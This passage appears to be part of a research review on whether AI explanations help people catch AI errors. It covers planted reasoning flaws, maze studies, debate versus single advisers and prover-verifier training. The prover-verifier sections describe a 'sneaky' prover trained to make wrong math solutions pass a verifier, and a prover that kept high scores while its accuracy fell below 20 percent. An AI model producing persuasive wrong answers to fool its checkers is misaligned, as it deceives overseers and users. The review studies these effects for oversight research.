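The loan experiment measured both how well participants thought they understood the system and how well they did on a test. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chats. For the test, participants named the three facts that had most influenced their decision, and the researchers compared these with a ranking of the facts that had most influenced the AI's prediction. People who talked to GPT-4 matched that ranking significantly worse than people who used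 any other interface. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that conversational interfaces can give people a better understanding than the dashboard, although the researchers found no support for that hypothesis in their test.

They suggest that the conversation produced an illusion of explanatory depth. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because participants didn't explain the system and then rate their understanding again. The measure of tested understanding is also indirect. Someone could know that the AI relied on an applicant's credit history and still name income as the main influence on their own decision. Having participants predict the AI's advice on new applications would have been a cleaner test.

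People who talked to GPT-4 took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard and 22 for the advice alone. They also had the poorest match with the AI's reasons and kept the fewest of their own correct decisions, even though longer engagement with an explanation is sometimes taken as a sign that people are thinking about it.

### Contradictions, gaps and a confident tone

Readers sometimes catch a bad argument because it contradicts itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes it roughly half. People still accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83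 percent of those whose explanations were consistent. Because the contradictions were not randomly assigned and appeared in only three questions, differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted flaws in a model's reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers one social situation, in a picture and a short text, along with the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and the reasoning for it. The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for errors, then either left it unchanged, removed an important step, inserted a contradiction, or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

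| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

If a reported error counts as a hit when the reasoning is flawed and as a false alarm when it is sound, d′ is about 0.75 for missing steps, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details. Participants were much better at noticing a statement that conflicted with another statement or with the picture than at noticing a missing step. This is worrying because missing steps were also the most common flaw that an automated judge found in the ordinary reasoning of six models. But some missing steps may not have been real flaws to the reader. People often leave out obvious premises, and a participant who filled in the gap might reasonably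 have reported no error.

In the study by Park and colleagues, participants who reported a planted flaw agreed with the verdict less than those who missed it (3.30 compared with 4.08) and trusted the system less (1.99 compared with 3.12). Those who missed it responded much like people who had read sound reasoning. People therefore seem to have adjusted their trust reasonably once they noticed a problem, and the difficulty was noticing it. This differs slightly from the researchers' description of trust and agreement as decoupled from scrutiny. Disagreement could also have led people to notice the flaw, since those who dislike a verdict may search harder for faults in the argument. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that agreeing with a verdict makes people pay less attention.

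They also randomly assigned each text a neutral tone, a hedged one with words such as "might" and "perhaps", or a confident one with words such as "definitely" and "clear". With hedged wording, 50.4 percent reported an error, compared with 47.0 percent for neutral wording and 40.5 percent for confident wording. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust, so measuring trust alone would have missed that fewer people reported errors when the wording was confident.

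The paper interprets the drop as a failure to notice errors. But the averages for each tone appear to include both sound and flawed reasoning, because the detection rates for the three kinds of flaw alone would average about 58 percent. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any errors, including false alarms, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. Deciding between these explanations would require separate error reports for flawed and sound reasoning in each tone. The practical advice may be the same, since more flaws go unreported either way, but training readers to look harder would help only if they had stopped noticing the errors.

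Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment can't estimate what explanations add. Moral verdicts also rarely have an agreed right answer. The experiment does help explain how readers making an honest effort can miss errors in a fluent rationale, since participants answered the question about errors first, which gave them all a reason to look for them.

The default style of a language model's answers may lead people to expect too much of the model before they examine any of its claims. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, which found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations.

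### Whether readers can check

Before participants saw the AI's answer, Palod and colleagues also asked them whether they knew how to solve each problem. The table gives the percentage of answers that participants judged correctly.

| | Knew the answer at once | Might solve it with more time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Summary of the trace | 79% | 52% | 57% |
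| Reasoning trace | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| One-sided rationale | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 62% | 64% | 57% |

People who thought they knew the answer judged the AI's answer well without an explanation, and no type of explanation raised their score. They had already written down their own answer, which gave them something to compare with the AI's. People who couldn't solve the problem did no better than chance when they saw only the AI's answer. They did somewhat better with a trace but hardly better with a one-sided rationale. A trace for a wrong answer may show the model hesitating or changing its mind, which a rationale written on request leaves out. Nobody has tested this possibility on these data, though, and the subgroups are too small for the order of the conditions within any column to be reliable.

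Checking an explanation against outside sources seems to be more reliable, but most participants didn't do it. On the factual questions, 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When Theta's answer was wrong, participants got the question right 37 percent of the time if they opened a link, compared with 24 percent if they had links but ignored them. Some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click. Even when participants opened a link, they still ended up with Theta's wrong answer 63 percent of the time, although the pages were real and mostly accurate. Links to irrelevant or invented pages would presumably help less, and might make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

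The three tasks with acceptance rates differ in how far a reader could check the explanation by reading it. Someone with school mathematics can partly follow the steps in a solution to an exam problem. A reader has to look up the claims in a paragraph of facts about Brazil, unless two of them conflict. In the loan task, an applicant's creditworthiness depended on records that no explanation of the AI could supply, and a reader who knew that credit history had lowered a score still couldn't tell whether it should have. The effects on d′ follow the same order. Explanations in prose raised it by about 0.1 to 0.4 on the exam problems and by less than 0.2 on the factual questions, and lowered it by about half a point in the loan conversations with GPT-4. The heat maps also fit this pattern, since they helped factory workers who could compare the highlighted component with a picture of a faultless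 one. But the three experiments also differed in their participants, their explanations and how often the AI was wrong, so they can only suggest the pattern.

The four studies provide little evidence about experts. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people with limited knowledge. The other experiments recruited members of the public online, and where the researchers asked, few had any background in machine learning. A lawyer or engineer who reads a model's argument about their own subject can check more of it, and might notice the missing step that most of Park's participants overlooked. But the radiologists were experts too, and they accepted more of an AI's mistakes when they saw heat maps. Experts who read prose explanations may be no better protected.

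## Choosing explanations that make errors easier to catch

Heat maps helped factory workers catch an AI's mistakes, while conversations with GPT-4 led people to accept more bad advice about loans. Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check it. The account that best fits these mixed results is that people check when checking takes clearly less effort than doing the task, and when a wrong answer would have serious enough consequences to justify the effort. On this account, an explanation that is as hard to check as the task is to do will make little difference to whether people check, however detailed it is.

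### Five experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this account in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

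The first study varied maze size. People who saw only suggestions overrelied on them more in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in small ones (10 by 10). The highlighted path made no detectable difference in either, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes. In large mazes (50 by 50), the path reduced overreliance, and in an unplanned analysis, it also raised accuracy. Tracing a path through a small maze takes about as long as solving the maze, but in a large maze, tracing is much quicker.

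In the second study, the researchers replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". These described the same route and contained the same mistakes, but the reader had to transfer each step to the maze. In medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions than with the highlights, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. Changing the format alone removed the benefit, so explaining answers in long passages of prose may also fail to help people catch errors.

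The third study made mistakes obvious by turning the path blue once it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. They saw only about 45 wrong suggestions in total, so the true acceptance rate could still be several percent, but the result suggests that people seldom accept an answer they can plainly see is wrong.

In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the fifth, participants repeatedly chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller payment for solving one with both the suggestion and an explanation. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment after each choice to find out how much people would give up for the explanation. Participants gave up about 17 credits more for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in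 small ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions.

The payment results are the best evidence that overreliance is partly a choice. If it were a fixed weakness of human thinking, 50 cents should not have reduced it. But mazes are a favourable case because they have a definite answer, require no expertise, and came with explanations that always exposed the mistake. The effort explanation is also easy to fit to results after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal's explanations failed on reviews because the reviews were easy to judge alone, and on logic questions because the arguments were hard to follow, but nobody measured the effort involved in either task. Effort also doesn't explain the apartment experiments well. Noticing that an apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms took hardly any effort, yet people who saw the model's weights still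 tended to overlook it.

### Whether the reader can check at all

Readers cannot check some answers, however much effort they spend. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone decide a case only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They compare good explanations to solutions of certain computer science problems, which are slow to find but quick to check. For example, anyone can confirm that no two neighbouring regions match on a map coloured in three colours, even if a computer took a long time to find the colouring. On this view, the reader needs a valid justification they can follow, and the explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for the decision.

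Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. In all five tasks where they did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in three of the other 24, but in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough without explanations. The sorting may have made this pattern look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld did it themselves, using studies whose results were already published. The line between the two groups isn't always clear either, since they also hold that verifiability comes in degrees. Checking an explanation can also reveal a bad reason without showing whether the answer is wrong. In a maze, a path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's reason is bad, but the exit it chose might still be the right one.

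Highlighted words in a text usually show what influenced the AI, but readers can use them to check its answer only if they have some other knowledge of what the answer should be. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for or against that suggestion. The researchers rated a biography as hard if people working without the AI had disagreed about it.

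On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted slightly more. The evidence is modest because it comes from 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. The trend with difficulty was statistically significant for acceptance of wrong suggestions (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, highlights had no significant effect in any group on how much the AI's suggestions raised agreement with the wrong answer.

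Explanations were more useful in harder mazes but less useful in harder biographies. A large maze takes more work, but people can still check the path through it. A hard biography is no longer than an easy one, but the reader can't tell which of two answers is right. Someone who is unsure whether a text describes a physician or a surgeon gains little from learning that the AI relied on the word "patients". The factory workers also saw only what had influenced the AI, but they could compare it with a picture of a faultless product. To judge whether an explanation will help, a developer therefore needs to know both its type and what the reader can compare it with.

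### Making people think before they accept

If people skip checking because accepting is easier, a designer can make accepting harder. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and doctors already use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants. The task was to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photograph of a meal and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. Some participants decided first and could revise their decision after seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these groups also saw a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure.

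Taken together, the three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation at once. People still accepted some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better without the AI. Because the main result pools the designs, it doesn't show how much deciding first helps by itself. The apartment experiments give some separate support, since people who estimated a price before seeing the model corrected its mistakes better if they could also see its weights.

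Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing designs made people rely less on correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. If deciding first lowered loan staff's acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations by ten percentage points, the staff would make fewer correct decisions overall whenever the model was right more than half the time. An evaluation that counted only the wrong recommendations they accepted would still show an improvement.

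People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose designs by user satisfaction would reject the most effective ones. The designs mainly helped participants with a high need for cognition, meaning people who like mentally demanding tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. An average improvement can therefore hide a group of users who are no better protected than before and who may have needed protection most.

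### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Another approach is to leave out the AI's answer, so that people can't simply accept it. In Palod's exam experiment, people saw an answer with arguments for and against it. Under the "evaluative AI" framework that the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023, the system instead gives evidence for and against each option, and the person draws the conclusion.

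Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested this with 375 people in Germany. Participants estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each person, such as age, education and working hours. The evidence was the facts that had raised or lowered a simple model's estimate, shown in a chart and in words. The study scored participants by the average squared difference between their estimates and the truth, counting an above-median income as 1 and any other as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25.

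| What people saw | Average score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| The model's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| The estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The group that had to request the evidence came closest to Miller's proposal and scored worst, but the differences in scores were not statistically significant. With only four estimates per person, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The evidence did make people slower. Only 63 percent of the request group opened both sides of the evidence for every estimate.

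An experiment by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz describes, had the opposite result. People who classified house prices as low, medium or high from six facts made better decisions when they got evidence without a recommendation, and took no longer. The tasks may explain the difference, since people can weigh six facts about a house more easily than 20 about a stranger. In both cases, though, the evidence came from a model and described what had influenced its estimate. Removing the recommendation doesn't make such evidence checkable, and the evidence can still mislead people when the model is wrong. Researchers also lose their usual measure of the problem, how often people accept a wrong recommendation, and have to measure accuracy on the cases where the evidence favored the wrong answer.

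### Two debaters or one adviser

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Debate is meant to give each system a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge doesn't have to find them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can ask it questions.

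Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had human judges answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI systems could read. Two AI debaters argued for three rounds and could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. The judges were right 88 percent of the time with two debaters, 78 percent with one AI adviser, and 60 percent with only the question and the possible answers. People who can read the story get about 89 percent of such questions right, so debate nearly made up for not having read it.

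The researchers also made the systems more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. When a language model acted as judge, more persuasive debaters raised its accuracy, while more persuasive single advisers lowered it. A single adviser that becomes more persuasive also gets better at defending wrong answers, but in a debate the side defending the truth gained more from the added persuasiveness, at least on these stories. This matters for explanations generally because developers who train a system on human approval are likely to make it more persuasive.

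Two later experiments tested people on real-world claims. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on Covid-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten little-known developments in science and technology and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each participant judged a single case.

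| What people judged | With a single adviser | With two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden story | 78%, compared with 60% without help | 88%, compared with 60% without help |
| Claims about Covid-19 | From 61.4% to 60.0% | From 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Little-known science and technology | From 51.3% to 48.8% | From 41.3% to 57.6% |

In all three experiments, people did better with debate than with a single adviser. But the 16-point rise in the last one is less impressive than it seems, because the group began well below the 50 percent expected from guessing and had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 92 members, too few to reliably distinguish its final score of 57.6 percent from guessing. Debate seems to have weakened false beliefs without giving people a dependable way to find the truth. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over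 to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not significant.

The single adviser helped in the first experiment but not in the other two, probably because the judges of the stories could rely on the marked quotations. In earlier research that Carro and colleagues review, debate similarly works best when the debaters can see a source that the judge can't. Without that advantage, it doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The benefit also doesn't reliably extend to language models as judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop wasn't statistically significant.

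An adviser that is wrong half the time is a harsher test than a product that is usually right, since people could sensibly accept most of that product's answers. Part of debate's advantage may come from showing judges the case for each answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that when one study compared debate with several alternatives, the strongest alternative gave each answer its own adviser, with no exchange between them. That design would be a good one to try first because judges have less to read. To detect failure in either design, researchers should count how many judges who started with the right answer the wrong side persuaded to change it.

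### Telling people whether they were right

People might also learn from experience when to believe an AI, if they find out how their decisions turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the 74 studies in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

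Berger, Burton and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the combination did 0.30 better, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes no benefit. The estimated difference between the two situations was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

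This idea is plausible but still needs an experiment. None of the 74 studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to receive none, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The combined result for explanations with feedback draws on only 24 measurements, compared with 148 for explanations alone. The results are also compared with whichever performed better, the person or the AI, so they don't isolate what the explanations contributed.

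Feedback requires someone to establish the right answer soon enough for people to remember the case. Ana's lender could do this by auditing a sample of decisions against its written policy each week. It could not check as well who would have repaid a loan, because it never finds out about the people it refused. If staff learn from feedback only that the model is usually right, they may start accepting all its recommendations, and their accuracy will rise while they catch fewer mistakes. The lender would see this by tracking how often staff accept wrong recommendations over time, but not from an average over the whole trial.

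### Keeping human and AI judgements apart

The remaining option gives up on explanations. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, that is the decision. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The result is a majority vote among two people and the AI, in which the second person votes only when needed. If each person is right with probability p, the AI with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance of a correct decision is

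pa + p²(1 − a) + p(1 − p)a.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with the one who is right. If people and the AI are each right 80 percent of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of about 90 percent.

The researchers tested the method on ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses, detection of faked videos and predictions of rearrest, by combining judgements people had made without AI. It was more accurate in all ten than giving one person the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with other conditions, most of which added explanations to the AI's help, about equally well in two, and worse in three. Those three all involved fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from real ones.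 If people are right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, the formula gives a combined accuracy of only about 70 percent, so adding the human votes makes the result less accurate than the AI alone.

However, the method catches fewer of the AI's mistakes. Compared with giving people advice, it raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's advice, they adopted 34 percent of the right advice and 20 percent of the wrong advice. The second person, who broke the tie, sided with the AI in 71 percent of the cases where it was right and 53 percent of those where it was wrong. The two groups were therefore nearly equal in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 0.4 for people with advice and 0.5 for the tiebreakers. The method gained mostly by following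 the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. By these averages, the advantage would disappear if the AI were right less than about 53 percent of the time, or sooner if accepting a mistake does more harm than rejecting a right answer.

Separation also takes more labour. The second person had to decide 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task, while the comparison used one person for every case. An organisation that has the extra time should also consider other ways of using it, such as having two people review the AI's advice. Separation does protect people from persuasion, since nobody reads a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

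### Which option suits which reader

Readers who can check an answer need an explanation that lets them do so in less time than the task itself would take. For staff at Ana's lender, that might be a list of her monthly payments, each beside the record it came from, with the total as a share of her income. They could add up the figures regardless of how the model reached its recommendation. A paragraph on why her debts are worrying would take as long to read but wouldn't help them check the recommendation. The lender should also time how long checking takes, because if it takes as long as assessing the application from scratch, many staff will stop doing it. If staff still accept obvious mistakes, the lender could try having them decide before they see the model's recommendation, but it should then watch whether they reject more correct recommendations.

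Many people can check only parts of an answer. A manager who reads an AI's market analysis may be able to look up the sources but not judge the statistics. Sources helped people reject wrong answers in Kim's experiment, and an opposing argument can direct the reader to the claims worth looking up. Separating the steps also helps. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were better able to verify a data analysis when the AI divided it into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. But a few accurate quotations can make the rest of an answer look sound. A developer can test for this by planting errors both in the parts that readers can check and in the parts they can't. If readers catch only the errors in the parts they can check, someone else has to review the other parts.

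None of these experiments shows that an explanation dependably protects a reader who cannot check the answer. Debate comes closest, but judges were still wrong about unfamiliar science more than 40% of the time. Such a reader may still be good at the task, like a radiologist who can't verify a highlighted shadow but reads X-rays well. In that case it makes sense to collect the reader's judgement before the AI can influence it, and to call in a second person when the reader and the AI disagree. If the reader lacks that skill, their approval doesn't protect against mistakes, so the decision to use the AI's answer has to rest on the AI's measured accuracy on similar cases or on a review by someone who can check the answer.

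## Measuring what legibility costs in accuracy

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) measured the legibility tax by comparing the accuracy of a model trained only to get the right answer with that of a similar model also trained to make its output easy to check. The difference in accuracy means little unless the second model's output is easier to check, so an experiment also has to test how well readers can check each model's output.

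### Training a model against a small checker

Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, began by training a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers and not for readable working. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. As training continued, people who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

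The researchers then added a small model, the verifier, to check the solutions. In the main experiment, it had used about a thousandth of the large model's training computation. The large model, called the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles set by its prompt. In the helpful role, it had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. In the sneaky role, it had to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. Each round of training had three steps:

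1. The researchers trained the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that it learned to score the right ones higher.
2. They trained the prover in both roles against that verifier.
3. They stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's right ones, and added the new solutions to the verifier's training material for the next round.

Both models started every round from their original weights, so only the verifier's training material changed.

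The reward depended on how a solution's score, V, compared with the average score, M, of the other solutions in its batch:

R = a(V − M) if V is above M, and R = −1 otherwise.

Here a is 1 if the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. The helpful prover therefore received a reward of 2 for a solution that scored 2 points above average if it was right, and −2 if it was wrong.

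The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds but remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the prover's accuracy at about 60 percent and the other model's at about 80 percent, a legibility tax of about 20 points.

### Why the sneaky solutions matter

A model rewarded only for convincing a verifier can learn to convince it of wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues showed this in a version of the training that assigned the prover no role and rewarded it only for high scores from the verifier. In early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20 percent while its scores stayed high.

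The sneaky role puts such solutions into the verifier's training. If a tidy layout or a confident tone raises the score, the sneaky prover will learn to use it too, and the next verifier will need another way to tell right solutions from wrong ones. An early sneaky solution to a problem about selling lemonade rambled about whether the seller had a plan. A later one calculated how much two flatmates should each pay for paint to cover 1,150 square feet, when a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. Its only error was to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and charged each flatmate $100 instead of $75.

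The method can fail if the two roles write in different styles, because the verifier can then recognise the sneaky prover without checking any mathematics. A very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did no better than chance in the last round. With a reward that prioritised fitting the role over convincing the verifier, the styles stayed distinct, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

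The verifier's size matters too. A verifier ten times smaller than the main one led to repetitive nonsense, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. The researchers suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the solutions at all, and that a prover can too easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They also say that better training settings might have helped.

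### What people caught

The researchers tested whether solutions written for a small model also helped people by having 75 people make about 16,000 judgements under the 45-second limit. Participants saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so anyone who accepted everything would have scored 50 percent. As the helpful prover's training went on, participants judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end of training, they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved far more problems than that model. The paper's graphs of these results show overall accuracy but not how often people accepted wrong solutions.

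People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions started fairly high and fell over the rounds. This result comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice should have improved their accuracy, but fatigue could have reduced it, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

If the decline is real, it suggests that people and small verifiers miss similar mistakes, which would explain why training against a verifier helps people. But Kirchner and colleagues define output as legible to people only if people accept it when it is right and reject similar-looking output that is wrong. The main study supports the claim that people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, including those with unintended mistakes, but the pilot suggests that they became easier to fool with deliberately misleading solutions.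 Unlike the verifier, they had not learned from such solutions in earlier rounds.

Grade-school mathematics suits this method well. Every problem has a known answer, which the training needs to reward each role, and readers can check every step without specialist knowledge. Many adults could solve the problems themselves with a little more time, so the time limit is a stand-in for the difficulty of checking work beyond one's ability. The experiment does not show whether the training would help people check a diagnosis or a market analysis, or how much it would reduce accuracy on those tasks.

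Even in mathematics, the necessary loss of accuracy may be smaller than 20 points, because the helpful prover had to find its answer and justify it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem however worked best and a second could then justify the answer.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee tried this with small models. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A translator received the problem and the solver's solution and rewrote the solution for a smaller verifier. A sneaky translator wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers, and the researchers gave it the right answer so that it could argue for a different one. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer. This is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, and a translation is at best a valid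 justification.

Their theorem concerns a game in which the verifier commits to a scoring method and the translators then respond as well as they can. The game is in equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing strategy, exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every translation with the right answer and rejects every argument for a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues had proved a similar result for a single prover that also had to be right. The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is possible. It shows that the game's equilibrium is the desired outcome, but a small model or a hurried person acting as verifier may be unable to reach it.

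Kim and Lee measured accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| System | Accuracy | Legibility tax |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% | |
| Solver alone | 57.0% | |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% | 0.1 points |
| Single prover trained as in Kirchner's game | 22.3% | 34.7 points |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the design almost guarantees a low legibility tax. A translator that copied the answer and surrounded it with filler would score just as well. The method therefore works only if people can check the translations, and Kim and Lee tested no human readers. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured over two rounds, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round. They also acknowledge that the single prover may have done so badly partly because it could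 not reason before writing its proof.

The solver got 43 percent of the problems wrong, and a good translation of a wrong solution would make the mistake easy to see. The training did not consistently encourage this. When the solver was wrong, a translation that kept its answer lost 2 points if the verifier scored it below the average for its batch. If it scored above average, it lost one point per standard deviation above the average, which can't exceed about 1.7 points in a batch of four. The penalty was therefore always smaller when a wrong answer looked more convincing than average. A human study would need to test whether readers accept more of the solver's mistakes after translation.

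### Using weaker models as readers

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers use weaker models in place of human readers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from twelve models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They cut off correct traces at many points and had two much smaller models continue from there. Their measure, transfer utility, is the share of attempts that reach the right answer, averaged over the cutting points. A weak model should reach the right answer more often from a trace that includes all the necessary steps than from one that skips some.

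The paper's results only partly support the claim in its abstract that the most accurate models rank lowest. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81 percent, and ranked eleventh for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied at 70 percent as the next most accurate after the GPT-OSS models, ranked first and third. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. Its overall rankings of the twelve models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship in so small a group.

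These figures don't measure a legibility tax, because they compare different models. GPT-OSS-120B might have lost no accuracy if its developers had trained it to write fuller traces. Longer traces also tended to score higher, and a person may find a long trace harder to read even if it helps a small model more.

Transfer utility is also a flawed measure of checking because it uses only correct traces, so a weak model that blindly follows whatever it reads can score well. To address this, Roytburg and colleagues had weak models judge whether traces were right, including traces with planted errors. In mathematics, when a weak model flagged a trace as wrong, it was more often right if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation was about 0.9 for planted errors and 0.87 for naturally occurring ones. Controlling for length left the first above 0.8 but reduced the second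 to 0.48. On the logic questions, weak models raised fewer false alarms when transfer utility was high, but they didn't catch more errors.

On graduate-level science questions, no positive link remained once the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that a weak reader can recheck arithmetic from the page but not a scientific fact it doesn't know. The study included no human readers, so it's unclear how closely its rankings match what people can follow.

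### Ratings of readability

People's ratings give a different ranking. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate explanations of answers to questions about overlapping events. One question was where else a man had worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. A passage listed his jobs, including one at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. Each group of 25 people saw one of four kinds of explanation. Three were DeepSeek-R1's traces and two rewritings of them by another model. The fourth came from a program that named the type of time relation and quoted the relevant fact.

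| Explanation | Helped me understand the model's conclusion (1–5) | Mental demand (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning trace | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary of the trace | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Post-hoc explanation of the trace | 4.29 | 2.92 |
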